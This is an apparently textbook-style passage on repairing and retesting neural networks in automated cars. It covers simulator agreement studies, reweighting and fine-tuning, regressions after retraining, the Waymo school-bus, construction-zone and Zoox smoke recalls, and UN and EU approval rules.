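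*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, November 2026) measured how often the two kinds of simulator agree. The study ran 592 scenes in both, using two driving systems, Autoware Mini and the motion planner FrenetiX. The simulators agreed on whether the car failed in 78.5% of scenes for one system and 62.3% for the other. Nearly all of this agreement was on safe scenes, and both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of cases. The less detailed simulator caught at most about a quarter of the failures that the detailed one found.

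SimFusion saves compute by running some scenes in the simpler simulator instead of the detailed one. A small classifier, trained on scenes that ran in both, predicts whether the two will agree, based on settings such as the car's speed and the pedestrian's distance. If its confidence that they will agree is above 0.8, the scene runs in the simpler simulator, and otherwise in the detailed one. An evolutionary search then changes the most dangerous scenes to create new ones. The table shows the average number of failures per search that were confirmed in the detailed simulator.

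| Test | Detailed simulator only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking for a pedestrian | 76 | 247 |
| Another car cutting in | 129 | 177 |
| Lane change on a motorway | 16 | 44 |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures in the same time and needed 31% fewer runs in the detailed simulator. The classifier appears to account for only part of this gain, although Sorokin and colleagues credit it for the improvement. In their comparison on the lane change, SimFusion's advantage over a version that chose the simulator at random was 22%. The random version must therefore have found about 36 failures, still more than twice as many as the detailed simulator alone. Much of the gain apparently comes from being able to try more scenes.

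The simpler simulator misses some failures. When the team reran a sample of scenes that had passed in it, 20% of the braking scenes and 16% of the lane changes failed in the detailed simulator. A pass in the simpler simulator is therefore weak evidence of safety. The failure counts also do not give a probability, because SimFusion does not weight them.

Even a detailed simulator can differ from the road. Tian and colleagues recreated some of Apollo's simulated violations with a real car, which showed how often those violations also happened in reality, but not how many real failures the simulator had missed. To estimate that number, a team also has to take a random sample of the simulated tests that the driving system passed and repeat them on a test track.

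## Repairing a fault and testing again before release

Once a team has traced failures to a fault, it can change the network or how the car is equipped and used. Retraining may remove the fault, but the resulting network may have new ones. Keeping the car off flooded roads or adding a second sensor leaves the fault in place but makes it less likely to cause a crash.

### Ways to repair a fault

Collecting more data makes sense when the training set has few examples of a weak slice. If a detector misses wheelchair users because it learned from only 30 of them, recording several hundred more will probably help. Generated or altered images cost less and can show scenes that are too rare or dangerous to stage, but the network may learn the quirks of the program that made them. The team therefore has to test the repair on real cases. After retraining on altered images, the steering network in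 the Volkswagen Passat completed all 12 of its drives in real adverse conditions.

Reweighting makes the existing examples of a slice count for more in the loss. Suppose 200 of 10,000 training pedestrians are partly hidden. Counting each of them ten times raises their share of the total weight from 2% to 17% (2,000 / 11,800). This needs no new recordings, but it multiplies the effect of any wrong labels among the 200, and the network may memorise those 200 people instead of learning to find partly hidden pedestrians in general.

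Some faults come from the design of the network. If a pedestrian is 20 pixels tall in the camera image and the network first shrinks the image to a quarter of its height, only 5 pixels remain, and training on more pictures of distant pedestrians won't bring back the lost detail. A network that takes larger images might detect the pedestrian, but it would need more computing time, and the team would have to repeat every test, including the one for response time.

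Restricting the operational design domain is usually the fastest option. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that it might not be able to cross, and drove on at reduced speed. That same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads, according to its recall filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on a final remedy when it filed on 6 May. Training on more pictures of water would not obviously have helped, since the car had already detected the water. How well the restriction works depends on how well Waymo can predict where roads will flood.

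A second sensor helps if it fails at different times from the first, so if a camera fails in low sun, adding a radar is better than adding another camera. A *monitor* is a separate program that checks the network's input or output and can overrule the network. Monitors have faults too. For example, SMIRK's filter also rejected real pedestrians that the detector had found.

### A measured repair

Zhang and colleagues tried to repair a weakness that GH-ESD had found in detecting bicycles partly hidden by a person. They started with a trained Faster R-CNN detector and a public set of 3,252 photographs containing 7,113 bicycles. They gave one version of the detector plain *fine-tuning* (further training from the existing weights) and the other fine-tuning with group weights. The scores are averages over three repetitions. Average recall is the share of bicycles found, averaged over several overlap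 thresholds.

| Detector | Average precision, bicycles | Average recall, bicycles |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 27.2 | 39.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 28.6 | 41.1 |
| Fine-tuning with group weights | 33.6 | 47.1 |

For the group weights, the program sorted objects by class and by whether GH-ESD had found a partly hidden bicycle in the same image, with a match score of at least 0.9. All groups started with equal weight, however few objects they contained. After each batch of images, the program updated the weights:

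new weight = old weight × e^(0.00001 × the group's loss)

It then scaled the weights to add up to 1. Groups with a high loss should gain weight, but the factor is so small that they hardly do. Ten passes through 3,252 images in batches of 16 make about 2,030 updates. Even if one group's loss stayed higher than another's by 1 the whole time, its weight would end up only 2% larger (e^0.0203 ≈ 1.02). Any benefit from the weights must therefore come mainly from starting them equal, which lets a small group count as much as a large one.

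The weights may not explain the improvement. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the network's parameters, and Zhang and colleagues used 0.00005 with the groups and 0.00001 without them. Plain fine-tuning at the higher rate might have closed much of the 5-point gap. A fair comparison would run both versions at both learning rates.

Zhang and colleagues report scores only for bicycles as a whole, not for partly hidden ones, so the gain could have come from bicycles in plain view. They also don't report scores for the other classes in the data, such as cars and people. They trained both versions only on photographs with a bicycle in them, which could easily make a detector worse at finding buses.

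In a second experiment, researchers repaired image classifiers by retraining only the last layer, using slices from different search methods. For recognising blonde hair in photographs of celebrities, accuracy on the worst group reached 88.2% with slices from GH-ESD, 82.7% with Domino and 60.0% with FACTS. The repair procedure was the same each time, so a wrong diagnosis can apparently make the repair ineffective. On a set of bird pictures, the three methods came within 1.5 points of each other, less than the variation between runs.

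### Why retraining can break what worked

A network uses the same weights for many kinds of input, so changing them to correct its output for one kind changes its output for others too. The ten-neuron pedestrian detector from the discussion of neuron coverage missed a person in a dark coat by a dark van because it adds 1 for an upright shape, then subtracts 0.6 for dark clothing and 0.6 for a dark vehicle. Changing both 0.6s to 0.4 raises the score from −0.2 to 0.2, and the network now reports the person. But a dark coat on a clothes rail beside the same van activates the same three neurons, so the repaired network reports a pedestrian there too, where the old one correctly reported none. No choice of these weights can get both cases right, because the network has no neuron that distinguishes a person from a coat.

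Larger networks have more capacity to separate such cases, but fine-tuning only on the new ones doesn't train them to keep the old answers. The loss doesn't rise when the network forgets something that the new images don't contain. Researchers call the severe form of this *catastrophic forgetting*. Teams limit it by mixing old examples into the new training data, taking smaller training steps or changing only the last layers, but each of these methods also limits how much the repair can change.

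An average score hides the damage. Suppose a team tests the old and new versions of a network on the same 10,000 cases, and accuracy rises from 95% to 96%. That is a gain of 100 correct answers, but 100 cases that the old version got right are now wrong:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,400 | 100 | 9,500 |
| Old version wrong | 200 | 300 | 500 |
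| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The repair fixed 200 cases and broke 100, so the summary score improved, but a quarter of the remaining errors are new. Suppose 60 of the 100 broken cases are cyclists at dusk, and the test set has 400 such cyclists. If the old version missed 20 of them and the repair fixed none of those 20, the miss rate for this group rose from 5% to 20%.

Retraining a network changes some of its results even without a repair, because training starts from random numbers and takes the images in random order. A team can measure this effect by training the old version again on the same data from a different random start. If the retrained network fails 80 cases that the old one passed, and the repaired network fails 100 such cases, the repair may be responsible for few of those 100 failures. The team still has to examine all 100, because the car would have them whatever their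 cause.

Improving one network can also make other parts of the driving system work worse. If engineers tuned a planner to work with late detections of cyclists, it may brake too hard when the detections arrive earlier. The retest therefore has to include closed-loop tests.

### What the retest needs

If the team trained the network on the cases that revealed the fault, those cases can't show that the repair worked, because the network may have memorised them. The team needs fresh cases of the same fault, from other places and other days. Suppose the old network missed 40% of partly hidden pedestrians and the new one detects all 20 in a fresh set. If the miss rate were still 40%, the chance of detecting all 20 would be 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000, so the network has almost certainly improved. But by the 3/*n* rule, its miss rate could still be as high as about 15%. Confirming that the rate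 is no higher than 1% takes about 300 fresh cases without a miss.

The team can find what the repair has broken by comparing the original and repaired networks case by case on the old test set. A regression that affects 1 case in 1,000 has a 95% chance of turning up at least once in 3,000 independent cases. Someone should look at every case that went from right to wrong, starting with people and vehicles in the car's path. If the team has tried 15 repairs and kept the one with the best score on this set, it should do a final check on data it didn't use to choose the repair.

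Slices related to the repaired one need a closer look because they are likely to depend on the same weights. After a repair for bicycles behind people, these include people behind bicycles, bicycles behind parked cars, and people with no bicycle nearby. In the last of these, the detector may now report bicycles that aren't there. Suppose one related slice has 200 cases, and the repair fixed 2 and broke 14, lowering accuracy from, say, 94% to 88%. If the repair were equally likely to fix or break a case, the probability that at least 14 of the 16 changes would be for the worse is about 0.0021. This is below the threshold of 0.0025 for a team that checks 20 slices, so the drop counts as a real regression.

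A repair changes the network's weights, so proofs about the old network no longer apply. The team also has to repeat its automatic searches for failures with the same effort as before, since the repair may only have moved the boundary between success and failure.

### The school-bus recall

In the US, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In September 2025, Waymo's robotaxis began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. Waymo's account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (10 December 2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles.

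The driving system has features that keep it from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. The car then began to mistakenly conclude, on some occasions when it was waiting for a school bus, that it was blocking the bus, and it moved on. The features were older than the release and had been harmless until this update to another part of the software made them hazardous. The filing leaves the field for the cause blank and identifies the component only as the fifth-generation driving software. It does not state whether the prediction method is a neural network.

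Waymo engineers identified the behaviour in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed an update that stops the system from putting "not blocking the bus" ahead of staying still. The filing mentions "successful validation" before the update but not which cases it covered. Waymo knew of no collisions and 12 traffic citations for the behaviour, all from 25 September to 14 November. Shepardson (2025), in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, reports that Waymo believed its updates had meaningfully improved performance.

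The violations continued after the update. The school district in Austin recorded one on 1 December, two weeks after the last car received it, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy works. It had identified "a large number" of incidents, most of them after 17 November 2025, and wants to find out what caused those. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), which also reports 19 recorded violations in Austin and six in Atlanta.

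The update may have had an effect even though most incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the last car received the update, and almost 51 more weeks passed before the query. At a constant weekly rate, about 85% of the incidents would fall after the update, or about 80% allowing for roughly 15 weeks of school holidays. A share below that would point to some improvement. A proper comparison needs the number of stopped school buses that the cars met before and after the update, which NHTSA's notice does not give.

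*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo replied that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation. The first known case, on 22 September 2025, led to no citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring.

At least one later incident happened differently, with a remote worker involved. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, gives preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended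 stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

The November update could hardly have prevented this, because the car left after a person gave it a wrong answer, not to unblock the bus. A retest that only replayed the September and October cases would have missed the problem, as would a test of any network on its own. The relevant new cases were all encounters with a stopped school bus, including those in which the car asks for help.

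### Construction zones and smoke

Two recalls in 2026 followed a similar course. The table gives the figures from the latest filings, with the school-bus recall for comparison.

| Recall | Vehicles | First event listed | Update on all affected cars in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses (Waymo) | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 |
| Freeway construction zones (Waymo) | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 |
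| Heavy smoke (Zoox) | 105 | 20 June 2026 | 15 July 2026 |

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, decided on a recall on 8 June and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

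The two groups of events are closely related slices, since both end with a car in a construction zone, but in one the car ignores a sign at a ramp and in the other it crosses a line of cones from the next lane. Rerunning the Phoenix ramps after the first repair would have provided little evidence about how the cars handled cones. The learned models in Fail2Drive likewise depended on particular parts of a construction site, though the filing does not establish that Waymo's cars failed for the same reason.

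Waymo says the cars put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. Failing to recognise the zone would be a perception failure, while wrong priorities would be a planning failure. Waymo's wording leaves open which occurred in which car. The field for the cause is blank here too. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the regulator's reply to Waymo, classes the component only as self-driving software. The update addresses both possibilities by improving recognition and changing the priorities. It also makes the car slow down when it detects that it *may* be in a construction zone, which limits the harm if recognition fails again.

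The robotaxi company Zoox had only one event to work from. An empty car drove into heavy smoke at a fire that nobody had cordoned off, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". The report does not identify which part of the software was at fault, and its field for the cause is blank. Zoox first strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires, then released an update 25 days after the event.

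One event can show that a fault exists, but testing a repair takes many more. To claim with 95% confidence that the updated cars fail in at most 1 in 100 encounters with heavy smoke, Zoox would need about 300 independent encounters without a failure. It would have to stage or simulate nearly all of them. The filing contains no test results, so outsiders can't tell how many encounters Zoox tested.

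### What the law requires before release

Under US federal law, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet safety standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. These standards include no test of a driving network. NHTSA acts mainly after release, through investigations and recalls. Some states add their own conditions. California, for example, requires a permit for driverless cars. Zoox also had to report the smoke event to NHTSA under a federal exemption programme for automated vehicles.

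The United Nations body for vehicle rules adopted its first regulations for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The other, a global technical regulation, is for countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and has no force there until those countries turn it into national law.

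According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the global regulation requires a safety management system, monitoring after release, and tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads. Manufacturers must also present a *safety case*, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. UN News (2026) adds that auditors must check the safety management system and that simulators must meet strict credibility criteria.

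None of these summaries mentions a separate test of a neural network or a maximum miss rate. At a UN meeting in March, Japan's representative said that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A manufacturer may well include tests of the network in its safety case, but it chooses the tests and has to defend the limits.

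Regulation No. 185 may not have taken effect yet. In *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, ERTICO expected it to take effect about a month after adoption, but new UN vehicle regulations normally take at least six months, which would mean early 2027.

Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 has set the European Union's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Authorities audit the manufacturer's safety management, assess its documents and simulations, and test the vehicle on a track and on public roads. These tests also cover the behaviour of the whole vehicle. The EU's AI Act leaves most requirements for AI in vehicles to such sector rules, so it doesn't directly add a test of the network either.

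Future UN rules may deliberately not require network tests. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed to regulate AI in vehicles through the manufacturer's processes for data, development, validation, change control and monitoring. GlobalAutoRegs notes that this would avoid AI tests for each product and new approval for each model update. Manufacturers could deliver an urgent repair quickly, but no authority would have to test the retrained network before it reached the road. The manufacturer's own retest would have to catch any regression, and an auditor who checks only that a retest took place could fail to notice that the test cases were badly chosen.
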